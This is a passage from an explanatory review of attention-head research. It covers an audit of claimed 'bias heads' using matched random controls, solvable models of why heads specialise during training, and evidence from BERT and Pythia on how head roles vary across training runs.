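| Qwen, same layer as the head | 0.762 | 0.873 | 1 |
| Llama, same layer as the head | 0.708 | 0.795 | 7 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | 25 |

In the first three cases, removing the heads made the answers slightly or clearly less fair. Alam excluded the fourth, an apparent improvement of 0.127, because 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. No selection credibly reduced unfairness. By contrast, dropping the role-play instruction from the prompt cut Qwen's unfairness from 0.967 to 0.180 on a related set of questions.

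The heads' location didn't match the hypothesis either. Han and colleagues placed the bias heads in the last layer. Alam measured how much higher each head scored on unfair answers than on fair ones. The last four layers held between 7% and 15% of the total, depending on the model and the reading. If the total were spread evenly across all layers, those four would hold 14% in Qwen and 12.5% in Llama.

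A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so Alam reversed the selection, taking heads that ranked high for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Removing these heads turned eight of Qwen's refusals and 13 of Llama's into commitments to one group, with no changes in the other direction. The second reading gave eight and 16, with one change in the other direction. So the masking works, and 80 questions are enough to detect an effect.

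It is less clear that these heads are specialised for refusal. The small p-values for this result (2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for both models combined) come from a comparison with the unmodified model, and removing random heads can also reduce refusals. Removing one random set of ten heads eliminated all 19 of Qwen's refusals.

### How much random heads can do

That random set was one of ten matched controls that Alam drew for each model, replacing every selected head with another from the same layer. On Qwen, one draw left 54 of 80 answers unclassifiable. The other nine gave unfairness rates from 0.641 to 1.000, compared with 0.762 for the unmodified model. On Llama, the eight usable draws gave rates from 0.603 to 0.886.

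Comparing the selected heads with a single random set is therefore close to useless, because the result depends on which set was drawn. If the selected heads bring unfairness to 0.70, they look much better than a random set at 1.000 but worse than one at 0.641.

The same problem affects research on heads that supposedly direct a vision-language model to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, forced sets of 100 heads to attend either to the region with the right answer or to a wrong one, and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. Individual random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 sets that the discovery methods had found did significantly better than random.

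But some findings in the same study survived matched controls. When Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked the heads' access to the image, random sets had almost no effect, and two of the 12 discovered sets had a larger effect than all 250 random ones, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. The effect of random heads depends heavily on the intervention, so researchers have to measure it each time.

### Broken text that counts as fair

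Removing heads can also garble a model's answers. A garbled answer endorses no stereotype, so a poorly designed scoring rule counts it as fair. Suppose a model gives 70 unfair and 30 fair answers to 100 questions, and removing some heads garbles a fifth of each kind. That leaves 56 unfair answers, 24 fair ones and 20 that make no sense. Among the readable answers, 56 out of 80 are unfair, which is 70%, the same as before. If the garbled answers count as fair, the unfair share drops 14 points to 56%, even though the model is no less biased and a fifth of its answers are now useless.

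Leaving out the broken answers fixes this example, but not every case. In the Llama run with the apparent improvement of 0.127, 25 of 80 answers were unclassifiable. Of the other 55, 32 were unfair and 23 were fair, a rate of 0.582. Counting the 25 as fair would give 40% unfairness, and leaving them out gives 58%. But if all 25 would have been unfair had the model stayed intact, the figure is 57/80, or 71%, the same as for the unmodified model. Nobody knows what those answers would have been, and the damage may not affect fair and unfair answers equally. For this reason, Alam discarded any run in which more than 20% of the answers were unclassifiable.

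The faults can be subtle. On an earlier set of 100 questions, removing one random set of heads seemed to turn 19 of Qwen's unfair answers fair, but 14 of the 19 showed signs of breakdown, mostly doubled words such as "the the". Alam admits that an earlier version of the analysis counted unclassifiable answers as "not unfair". Alam also points out that Dasu and colleagues had also noted in an appendix that broken text scores low on bias by default, and that in one of their comparisons random pruning achieved the best bias score while increasing the model's perplexity about a millionfold.

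It is unclear whether this affected DiffHeads. The judge could answer only "Fair" or "Unfair", and a garbled answer fits neither definition well, since it neither refuses nor picks a group. Han and colleagues' usefulness tests would not detect damage that appears only on the bias questions. However, Llama's mathematics score stayed too high for the model to have been producing gibberish on every task.

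### Could the audit be wrong?

Alam's study used only 60 questions to find heads, compared with 2,516 in the original. It ran on a free cloud service, with the models' weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, and nobody knows how such rounding affects head scores. The fairness rules agreed with Alam's own judgement on 87% of a sample of 120 answers, and no one else checked them. The rules covered only the first 250 characters of each answer, and masking made answers longer. Qwen's starting rate of unfair answers also differed, at 76% in Alam's test and 32% in the comparable test by Han and colleagues.

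The size of the test set is probably not the problem, since eighty questions are easily enough to detect a drop as large as the one Han and colleagues reported. Head scores computed from separate halves of the data agreed closely, so the scores are not especially noisy either.

A more serious possibility is that Alam removed different heads from those Han and colleagues removed. Two reasonable readings of the published method gave almost entirely different sets of heads in Qwen, and Alam could not check either against the original code. A third reading might select heads that do what Han and colleagues reported. Their result would then hold, but their description of the method would still be too unclear to reproduce it reliably.

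Random variation doesn't easily explain the original result either. Masking the selected heads lowered one-turn unfairness by 29 points on Llama and 21 on Qwen. The best of Alam's usable random sets lowered it by about 11 and 12 points respectively. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a random set would have needed a much larger effect than any of Alam's usable sets to match the original result.

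The audit supports the conclusion that this procedure does not establish that bias is localised in the heads it selects. As Alam says explicitly, this does not show that bias isn't localised. Showing that would require ruling out every small set of heads, and Alam tried two selections per model. As of early December 2026, Han and colleagues seem not to have replied publicly, and no independent group seems to have repeated either study. If Han and colleagues published the list of heads they masked, others could test those heads against matched random sets and check the answers for broken text, which would settle much of the dispute.

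### Findings that pass stricter tests

Some claims about heads survive matched controls. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, looked for the heads in GPT-2 small that matter most for completing a repeated sequence of words. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The average for 1,000 random sets of heads from the same layers was 0.051, and none reached 0.412.

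This is a clear pass, with two qualifications. Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, whereas Alam removed ten together, which lets damage compound and may partly explain why Alam's random sets varied so much. The five heads also mattered for arithmetic, and their extra importance for copying was not reliably greater than that of random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun). They are therefore important, but not necessarily specific to copying. A set of bias heads could likewise matter more than random heads without being specific to bias.

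The strongest evidence for bias itself comes from an image model. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had CLIP, which matches pictures to text, sort photographs of people into 42 occupations. It mistook 78.2% of female doctors for nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors. The researchers then replaced the output of each of four selected heads, out of 384, with its average. Their bias measure, which is 0 if predictions don't depend on gender and 1 if they depend on it completely, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. When they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers, the measure stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

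This design avoids several of the problems with DiffHeads. The model writes no text that could break down, and every photograph has a correct label, so damage would lower accuracy, but overall accuracy rose slightly. Replacing a single head's output raised the share of female doctors whom the model recognised as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%. But replacing all four heads lowered accuracy on nurses by 5.4 points.

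Yasser and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their own study. They tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that most reduced the bias measure on the same images they used to report the result. They offer the random sets as an independent check, but they did not choose those sets through a similar search. Even so, the reduction is more than nine times the spread among the random sets, which a search of that size would be unlikely to produce by luck.

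The same procedure did not work for age. Replacing the outputs of the three selected heads lowered the age-bias measure only from 0.224 to 0.222, and slightly increased the bias for security guards, the occupation with the worst age bias. Age bias may be spread more widely through the model, or the method may be worse at finding the heads behind it. Yasser and colleagues leave that question open.

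## Why do heads that start out interchangeable come to differ?

Solvable models give the clearest explanations of how heads come to differ. They pair a small network with artificial data so that equations describe the whole course of learning, whereas ablation studies examine heads that already differ.

### Identical heads stay identical

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. At each step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ stand for all the weights of two heads in the same layer. Because of permutation symmetry, swapping the heads leaves the loss unchanged:

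$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = \mathcal{L}(w_2, w_1).$$

Now suppose that both heads have exactly the same weights, $w$. Differentiating the two sides gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_1}\bigg|_{(w,w)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_2}\bigg|_{(w,w)} .$$

The heads receive the same gradient, take the same step and are still identical afterwards, and so on for the rest of training. More data doesn't help. Neither does the random order of the examples, because every batch of examples produces a loss with the same symmetry. (Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can break the tie if it affects each head differently.)

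Specialisation therefore needs some initial difference between heads, and random starting weights supply one. But that difference is tiny compared with the differences in a trained model, so training has to amplify it. An invented loss with a single number per head shows how this can happen:

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = (1+ab)^2 .$$

The loss is lowest when $ab=-1$, so the two heads must have opposite signs. If both start at 0.5, they shrink together towards zero, and the loss gets stuck at 1. If they start at 0.51 and 0.49, they also shrink at first, but the gap between them grows at a rate proportional to its size. They end near 1.005 and −0.995, with a loss of zero. The point where both numbers are zero is a saddle point, meaning the loss is flat there but falls in some directions. The heads can move in those directions only if they differ, but even a slight difference is enough.

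Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, ran this test on a small attention model with three patterns to learn. They drew the starting attention weights at random from the range $-u$ to $u$ and set the value matrices to zero. The smaller they made $u$, the more slowly the model learned. At $u=0$, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the first pattern.

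### Finding one informative token

The symmetry argument shows that something has to push heads apart, but not when they separate or how they end up differing. *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, by Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, works out both for one task.

Each example in the task is a sequence of tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers. One token, at a random position, also contains a signal, and the model has to output that token. The signal is a combination of a few fixed directions, called features. The simplest version has two features, one always added with the same sign and the other with a random sign.

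The attention heads are as simple as possible. Head $h$ consists of one vector $k_h$, and it scores each token by taking the dot product of the token with $k_h$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the model averages the outputs of all heads. To see what a head has learned, one calculates its overlap with each feature direction $k_f^*$:

$$m_{hf} = k_h \cdot k_f^* .$$

A head with a large positive overlap attends to tokens that contain the feature with a plus sign, and a head with zero overlap ignores the feature. The constant feature suits every head equally well, but the flipping feature doesn't, because a head that attends to it when the sign is plus will attend away from it when the sign is minus. Two heads with opposite overlaps can cover both signs.

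The overlaps make it possible to solve the problem without tracking every weight, of which two heads in 10,000 dimensions have 20,000. Sagitova and colleagues prove that when the dimension $D$ is very large, the overlaps and a few other summary numbers follow a closed set of equations. Simulations with $D = 10{,}000$ matched the equations closely.

Learning happens in two phases. In the first, all the heads move together towards the average signal, which here is the constant feature. The time this takes doesn't increase with $D$. In the second, the heads separate along the flipping feature, and the time to reach this phase grows with the logarithm of $D$. In a simulation with two heads and ten tokens per sequence, the heads began to learn the constant feature at around time 1 and to separate at around time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Between those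 points, the overlaps with the flipping feature stayed close to zero. If the average signal is zero, the heads have nothing to learn together, and the overlaps barely move until the heads separate.

The plateau is another saddle point. A head with no overlap with the flipping feature gets no push in either direction, because the examples with a plus sign and those with a minus sign cancel out. Once it has a slight overlap, however, the loss falls as the overlap grows. For small overlaps $m_h$ with one such feature, and a weak average signal, the loss has the form

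$$\mathcal{E} \approx \mathcal{E}_0 + A\Big(\sum_h m_h\Big)^2 - B\sum_h m_h^2 ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive for sequences of three or more tokens. Suppose that two heads both have an overlap of 0.1. The loss changes by $0.04A - 0.02B$. If their overlaps are 0.1 and −0.1 instead, the first term vanishes and the loss changes by $-0.02B$, which is always an improvement. The loss therefore falls fastest when the heads split evenly, half in one direction and half in the other.

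The split isn't always even at first, since random starting weights can put too many heads on one side. In the simulations, misplaced heads sometimes crossed over later, until the two sides balanced.

### How long the heads take to separate

The length of the plateau follows from a short calculation. Near the saddle point, the overlap in the direction of fastest separation grows at a rate proportional to itself:

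$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = C\,m \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}.$$

$C$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, which measures how steeply the loss falls on either side of the saddle. In the formula for small overlaps, $C = 2B$.

A random vector in $D$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If $\eta$ is the size of the starting weights, the starting overlap is therefore about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$, up to a random factor $c$. Say that the heads have separated when the overlap reaches some small fixed value $\varepsilon$. Setting $m(\tau)=\varepsilon$ and solving for the time gives

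$$\tau = \frac{1}{C}\left[\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta} + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{c}\right] \approx \frac{\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)}{C}.$$

For example, if $D = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $C = 0.5$, then $\sqrt{D}/\eta$ is 100/0.01, or 10,000. Its natural logarithm is about 9.21, and dividing by 0.5 gives a separation time of about 18.4. Doubling $C$ halves this to 9.2. With $C$ still at 0.5, making $D$ a hundred times larger raises the time only from 18.4 to 23.0, because $D$ appears inside a logarithm.

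The approximation drops the term containing $\varepsilon$ and $c$. This term matters less as $D$ grows or $\eta$ shrinks, but it isn't negligible at these values. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the full formula gives 13.8 instead of 18.4. Random variation in the starting weights has a smaller effect, since doubling the starting overlap brings the separation forward by only $\log 2/0.5$, or about 1.4. Exponential growth thus makes the timing fairly predictable even though the starting weights are random.

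Sagitova and colleagues conjecture that, as $D$ grows, the time at which the heads separate, divided by the logarithm, approaches a fixed value. They support this with a heuristic argument and 100 simulated runs for each setting.

This calculation also explains why heads learn some features first. $B$, and therefore $C$, is proportional to the feature's variance, which measures how much it varies between examples. When features differ in strength, the heads separate along the strongest one, pause at a new saddle point, and then separate along the next. Features of equal strength emerge together. Sagitova and colleagues also trained ten heads to find a handwritten digit among patches of noise. The rescaled separation time for each digit approached a value that was specific to that digit and the same in every run.

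### All heads on one pattern, then one leaves

In the single-token task, heads separate by taking opposite sides of the same feature. In a language model, different heads also have to read from different places in the text. Yüksel and colleagues studied this with an artificial language in which the next token depends on the previous 12. These 12 positions form three groups of four, and each group affects the next token through its own matrix. The matrices differ in magnitude, so each group matters to a different degree.

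A transformer with one layer and three heads can solve the task by giving each head one group. By step 60 of training, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two stayed. By step 1,000, each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive, because every head learns the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative.

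To check that the predictions changed along with the attention, they trained separate transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. The full model's predictions came to resemble those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model, and finally the 12-token model.

They explain both phases with a simplified regression task in which each group is a single position. If the strongest pattern requires a total contribution of 6, three heads that start out identical all converge on it and contribute 2 each. Heads that start out nearly identical follow the same path for a while. If their starting weights differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the theorem guarantees that they stay within $\varepsilon e^{ct}$ of the shared path, where $c$ is a constant, until a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. By then the gap may have grown to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so an initial difference of 0.0001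 may have become 0.01. The time is logarithmic because small differences grow exponentially, as in the escape-time formula.

When one head switches from the first pattern to the second, its value matrix changes before its attention does, because softmax attention concentrated on one position responds only weakly to the gradient. For a time, the head reads from the first position but applies the transformation suited to the second, which adds an error to the output. The other two heads cancel that error by learning its negative. As the switching head's attention moves to the second position, the error and the correction both fade. The two remaining heads end up contributing 3 each to the first pattern, and the switching head handles the second alone. Yüksel and colleagues found the same temporary correction in a transformer trained on the original task, which is good evidence that the theory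 captures the mechanism and not just the order of events.

The theorem about the second pattern assumes that the departing head already leans slightly towards that pattern and never returns to the first one. The proof therefore shows where such a head ends up, but not how it came to lean that way. In simulations and in trained transformers, small random differences were enough to produce this lean.

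Differences in importance also determine how clearly the stages separate. When Yüksel and colleagues made the three groups equally important, the model learned one at random and then the other two at the same time. With larger gaps in importance, it learned them in three distinct stages. When the order was reversed, so that the most distant tokens mattered most, the heads still crowded together first and then spread out.

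### Does each head get its own job?

The earlier paper *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear answer for a solvable case. The model sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to predict the output for a new input. The outputs combine several independent linear regression tasks. Each task's rule changes from one prompt to the next, so the model has to infer it from the examples in the prompt.

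Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that training goes through three phases. During a warm-up, the loss falls slowly and each head becomes slightly more tuned to one task. Then the loss drops suddenly as the heads specialise and stop interfering with one another. Finally, the weights settle, with one head providing most of the output for each task. If there are more heads than tasks, they find that the output of the unused heads shrinks. When the numbers of heads and tasks are equal, the best possible single-head model has a larger error than the multi-head model, by a factor of about the number of heads.

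However, the proof assumes that the initial weights already line up with the way the data divide into tasks. Under this assumption, the head that starts with an advantage on a task comes to specialise in it. The theorem thus shows how training can turn a slight preference into a full division of labour.

In other solvable models, heads divide the work less neatly. Sagitova and colleagues found that with ordinary softmax, each head learns a combination of features. With two features, four heads cover the four possible combinations of signs. With a version of softmax that normalises attention across all heads together, the heads tended to learn single features. In the handwriting experiment, softmax heads learned blends of several digits, while the modified heads learned recognisable individual digits. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes how, for some numbers of heads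 and tasks, a model handles several regression tasks through superposition instead of a simple allocation.

Spare heads also behave differently from one model to another. In the regression model of Chen, Sheen and colleagues, they fade away and do no harm. In the single-token model, they add noise, because softmax weights always add up to one, so a head copies something even when nothing is relevant. Sagitova and colleagues could remove roughly all but one head per feature from their trained models without much loss. Michel and colleagues similarly found that a good share of the heads in real models are dispensable, though many other mechanisms could produce that result.

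Researchers have also solved cases with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Sagitova and colleagues discuss work by Zhang and colleagues in which heads align one after another with the directions in which the input data vary. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), Zhang and colleagues also showed that merging the key and query matrices into one, a common simplification, can markedly change the course of learning.

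In all these models, small differences between heads grow and learning happens in stages. A trained head has one job in some of them but not in others, depending on the task and on details of the attention formula.

### How much data specialisation needs

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees new text at every step, so training time and the amount of data increase together. Heads that separate late might have been slow to leave a saddle point, or the model might not yet have seen enough examples to detect the feature. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová distinguish these explanations in *Attention Head Specialization*. They take the single-token task, fix a dataset of $N$ sequences, and study the best solution once training has finished. The relevant quantity is the number of samples per dimension, $\alpha = N/D$.

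For the task with one constant and one flipping feature, they find a threshold. Below it, the best solution on the training data has two identical heads, both tuned to the constant feature. Longer training wouldn't separate them, because making the heads different wouldn't lower the total of training error and regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Above the threshold, the two heads in the best solution have opposite overlaps with the flipping feature. The overlaps grow continuously from zero, but the error curve has a kink at the threshold. Physicists call this a second-order phase transition.

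With weak regularisation, a third phase appears between these two. The heads have different weights, but the differences only fit random quirks of the training sample. Both heads overlap equally with the constant feature and not at all with the flipping feature, so they have differentiated without specialising. This phase can delay specialisation, so that the heads need more data before they learn the flipping feature.

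When there are several features of unequal strength and no constant feature, the heads pick them up from strongest to weakest as the amount of data grows, with a separate threshold for each feature. Heads also learn features in this order during training, but for a different reason. Here the order is a property of the best solution for a given amount of data, however that solution is found.

Catteau and colleagues also calculated what an ideal statistical method could achieve on the same data. It can detect a feature of variance $\nu$ only if

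$$\alpha\,\nu^2 > 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad N > \frac{D}{\nu^2}.$$

With $D = 10{,}000$, a feature of variance 2 requires more than 2,500 sequences and a feature of variance 1 more than 10,000. With fewer sequences, no method could find the feature, so no head could specialise in it. The attention heads need more sequences than this minimum.

The thresholds for the attention model come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics. They depend on an assumption about the structure of the solutions that nobody has proved for this problem. The trained models agreed with the predictions in the cases that Catteau and colleagues simulated, using ten random seeds per setting.

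They also connect the data threshold to the escape time. When the starting weights are very small and the regularisation is very strong, the same curvature $C$ controls both:

$$\frac{\tau}{\log(\sqrt{D}/\eta)} \to \frac{1}{C}, \qquad \frac{\alpha_c}{\lambda} \to \frac{1}{C},$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the threshold in samples per dimension and $\lambda$ is the strength of the regularisation. In this limit, a feature with twice the curvature takes half as long to separate the heads and needs half as much data. The exact correspondence holds only in the limit, but simulations at moderate settings came close to it.

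In Yüksel and colleagues' task, the model similarly completed fewer stages when it had less training data. With 600 training samples, it attended mostly to the two most important groups and gave very little weight to the third. Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment on datasets of fixed size, training each model until it stopped changing. They found that as the datasets grew, the predictions moved closer to those of a model using one group, then two, then all three.

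### A threshold with only one head

Sudden changes don't always come from heads dividing up work. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a model with one head, where there is no symmetry between heads to break. The head has to copy the previous token, as the earlier of the two heads does in the induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues described.

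Lavie and colleagues use a Bayesian approach. They start with a probability distribution over possible weights, update it on the training data, and find the most probable attention pattern for each amount of data. The two candidate patterns are equal attention to every token and copying, which attends only to the previous token. With few training sequences, equal attention is more probable. Copying fits the data better but requires more extreme attention scores, which the starting distribution makes unlikely. As the data accumulate, the better fit outweighs this low starting probability. In their main example, the most probable pattern switches abruptly from equal attention to copying at around 300 training sequences, and the loss drops abruptly too. Networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, switched at the same point.

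With linear attention, the head instead learns first to attend equally to all tokens, in a continuous transition, and then shifts gradually towards copying. Whether a head appears suddenly can therefore depend on the attention formula, even when the task and the amount of data are the same.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax attention, the copying head appears without warning. This doesn't hold for all softmax models. Catteau and colleagues also found transitions with softmax, but there the overlaps grow continuously from zero. Random fluctuations usually grow before a continuous transition, so researchers could look for them. The two tasks differ in several ways, so it is too early to expect all specialised heads to appear in the same way.

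### Grammar heads in BERT

The best evidence that something similar happens with real language comes from BERT. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models with three random seeds and tracked the heads that link words to their grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object, using the same kind of score as Clark and colleagues.

The score stayed low at first, then rose sharply within a brief window, at about the same point in every run. The loss fell steeply at the same time, over some 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, the models became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The consistent timing fits the escape-time formula, in which the random start has little effect on when heads separate. But there were only three runs, and other explanations would also predict consistent timing.

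Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested whether the grammar heads mattered for learning by adding a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. The grammar heads then failed to form, and the model did not suddenly improve on grammatical sentences. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone. However, the penalty makes it harder for any head to read from related words for any purpose, so it may have harmed the model in other ways.

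Rewarding grammatical attention improved the model early on but made it worse later. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model for a while, though the advantage stopped being statistically significant with longer training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy that the model can learn early. The appearance of these heads seems to matter for grammar, but they also found that, across random seeds, finished models with higher grammar-attention scores were not reliably better at it.

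Catteau and colleagues repeated the experiment, varying the amount of data. They trained BERT-Small, which has four layers of eight heads, on fixed datasets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences from books and Wikipedia, with five seeds for each dataset size. They trained each model well past the point where it began to overfit, selected the version with the lowest loss on held-out text, and scored its heads on 1,000 annotated sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*.

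The grammar score was low for small datasets and rose sharply over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. Models trained on too little data began to overfit early, and their heads never developed the grammatical pattern. The sharp rise appeared at every learning rate that Catteau and colleagues tried, from half to four times the original. Scores also varied more between seeds near the transition, as expected near a second-order phase transition.

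This resembles the solvable model, but it is weaker evidence than the resemblance suggests. A finite experiment can show a steep rise but not a mathematical threshold. The main score also takes the best single head over all grammatical relations, so it shows that some head has learned to track grammar, not that several heads have divided the work. The amount of data needed also depends partly on the learning rate, because the selected version depends on when overfitting begins.

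One result doesn't fit the solvable model well. Catteau and colleagues also scored the four most common relations separately, including those linking determiners to nouns and subjects to verbs. If these relations were independent features of different strengths, their heads should have appeared at different dataset sizes, with the strongest first, but all four appeared at about the same dataset size. The relations may happen to be similar in strength, or they may depend on some shared ability that the model has to learn first. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

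### Which features get heads first

The solvable models imply that heads should pick up strong statistical features earlier in training, and with less data, than weak ones. Heads should pick up equally strong features at about the same time. If a feature is too weak for the amount of data available, no head should specialise in it, however long training continues. Researchers could test these predictions in larger models.

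Strength has a precise but different meaning in each model. In the single-token task, it is the variance of the feature. In the task of Yüksel and colleagues, it is the size of the matrix through which a group of earlier tokens affects the next one. In both, it reflects how much using the feature improves the model's predictions, which isn't the same as how often the feature occurs. The constant feature in the single-token task is present in every sequence, but the heads don't need to differ to learn it.

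For social bias, the prediction would be that heads learn a stereotype early if it helps a lot in predicting the training text, and late or never if it helps only slightly. The bias-head studies can't test this because they mostly examine finished models. Researchers would have to measure how much each stereotype helps predict the text, then track the heads through training. Even if the prediction held, it would cover only which stereotypes heads learn and when, not which heads learn them.

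## Why does one particular head take a role and not another?

In the solvable models, heads separate because training amplifies small differences in their starting weights. This doesn't explain which roles appear in a real language model, when they appear, or which heads take them. Researchers can study these questions separately by training the same model several times with different random seeds. Whatever recurs in every run probably comes from the data, the architecture or the training method, while whatever varies depends on chance. In the runs compared so far, the roles and their timing recur much more reliably than the heads that fill them.

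### The same roles in different heads

Wang and colleagues, who tracked the complexity of each head in a small two-layer model, trained that model four times. Their measure of complexity, the refined local learning coefficient, has an exact definition. Hold the rest of the model fixed and consider all settings of the head's weights, close to the trained ones, that change the loss by less than a small tolerance $t$. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of that region. The coefficient counts how many times the volume halves when the tolerance halves:

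$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)} .$$

Suppose a head had only one weight, $w$, with its best value at zero. If the loss rises by $w^2$, the values that raise it by at most $t$ lie between $-\sqrt{t}$ and $\sqrt{t}$. Halving $t$ shrinks that range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises by only $w^4$, the same calculation gives $\lambda = 1/4$. If the weight doesn't affect the loss at all, the range doesn't shrink and $\lambda = 0$. A low $\lambda$ means that many settings of the head would do nearly as well.

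A real head has thousands of weights, so nobody can compute this volume directly. Wang and colleagues instead change the weights slightly at random around their trained values and average the rise in loss. They caution that the numbers may be inaccurate, but they expect the ranking of heads to be right.

The heads fell into four types according to how this estimate changed over training. A current-token head attends to the token it is processing, and a previous-token head attends to the one before. Induction heads continue repeated patterns. Wang and colleagues call the rest multigram heads, because removing them mostly harms the prediction of common short sequences. The table shows which heads became current-token, previous-token and induction heads in each run. Each layer has eight heads, numbered 0 to 7.

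| Run | Current-token head (layer 1) | Previous-token heads (layer 1) | Induction heads (layer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Every run produced all three roles, but which heads took each role, and how many, varied between runs. Head 6 became the current-token head twice, but this means little because, with eight positions and four runs, at least one such match would occur by chance 59% of the time.

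Heads of each type also developed similarly across runs. When Wang and colleagues grouped heads by the curves from the first run, the same groups fitted most heads in the other runs. Exceptions included a previous-token head in the second run that was grouped with the current-token heads.

### Regular timing, irregular location

Four runs of a model with 3 million parameters are a small sample. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, allows larger comparisons because it includes checkpoints from throughout training and several seeds for the smaller sizes. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, Trott measured how much attention each head gave to the previous token in English stories and recorded the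 highest value in each model.

This peak rose sharply between about steps 500 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A single smooth function of the training step alone explained 95% of the variance in the peak across all seeds and model sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

The 95% covers the whole rise and plateau, not just the onset. It also comes from the strongest head in each model, whichever head that is, so it doesn't measure location. Trott found that location was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and location varied even more between model sizes. Trott measured only attention, so some of these heads may have little effect on the model's predictions.

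Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same combination for a more specific behaviour. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" (meat) or "friendly" (an animal). They also tested how well the model's vectors for the noun predicted people's judgements of whether two uses had related meanings.

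In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, attention to the clarifying word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the match with human judgements improved sharply around the same time. But the head that attended most strongly to that word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. This suggests that in a new run the head is about equally likely to form in either layer, although nine runs give only a rough estimate.

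Rivière and Trott tested how heads affect the model's behaviour only in the main version of each model, not in every seed. In the smallest model, disabling the attention of two layer-3 heads harmed its handling of ambiguous words more than disabling two other heads in that layer. But one head in the first pair was mostly a previous-token head. When the researchers inserted "kind of" before the noun, it attended to "of" instead of the clarifying word, while the other head in the pair still attended to the right word. The role that recurs across seeds may therefore be simpler than the task researchers used to find it.

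The variation between runs also depends on the training method. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that training with AdamW, a common optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads considerably more consistent between retrained copies of a model. Heads in the middle layers differed most, and deeper models varied more. The residual stream, to which all the heads add their outputs, varied much less than the heads did, so heads can divide the work differently and still produce similar totals.

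### One head in one run, at least three in another

The number of heads that carry out a task can vary too. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which has 144 heads. One of the tasks was indirect-object identification, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

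The researchers took a second prompt in which Mary was the repeated name, so the right answer was "John". They then used activation patching to copy the outputs of selected heads at the last token from this prompt into the model's run on the original prompt. If the model switched to "John", those heads carried the answer. The researchers counted a set of heads as sufficient if this worked on more than 90% of 1,000 pairs of prompts.

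All ten runs ended with accuracy between 91% and 99%. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

The 90% cut-off exaggerates some of these differences, since a head that succeeds on 91% of pairs counts as sufficient and one that succeeds on 89% doesn't. But the cut-off can't explain why the best head succeeded on 99.4% of pairs in one run, while the best of all 144 heads in another run succeeded on only 23.6%. Two researchers who each studied one of these models would disagree about whether a single head does the job or the job is spread out, and both would be right about the model they studied.

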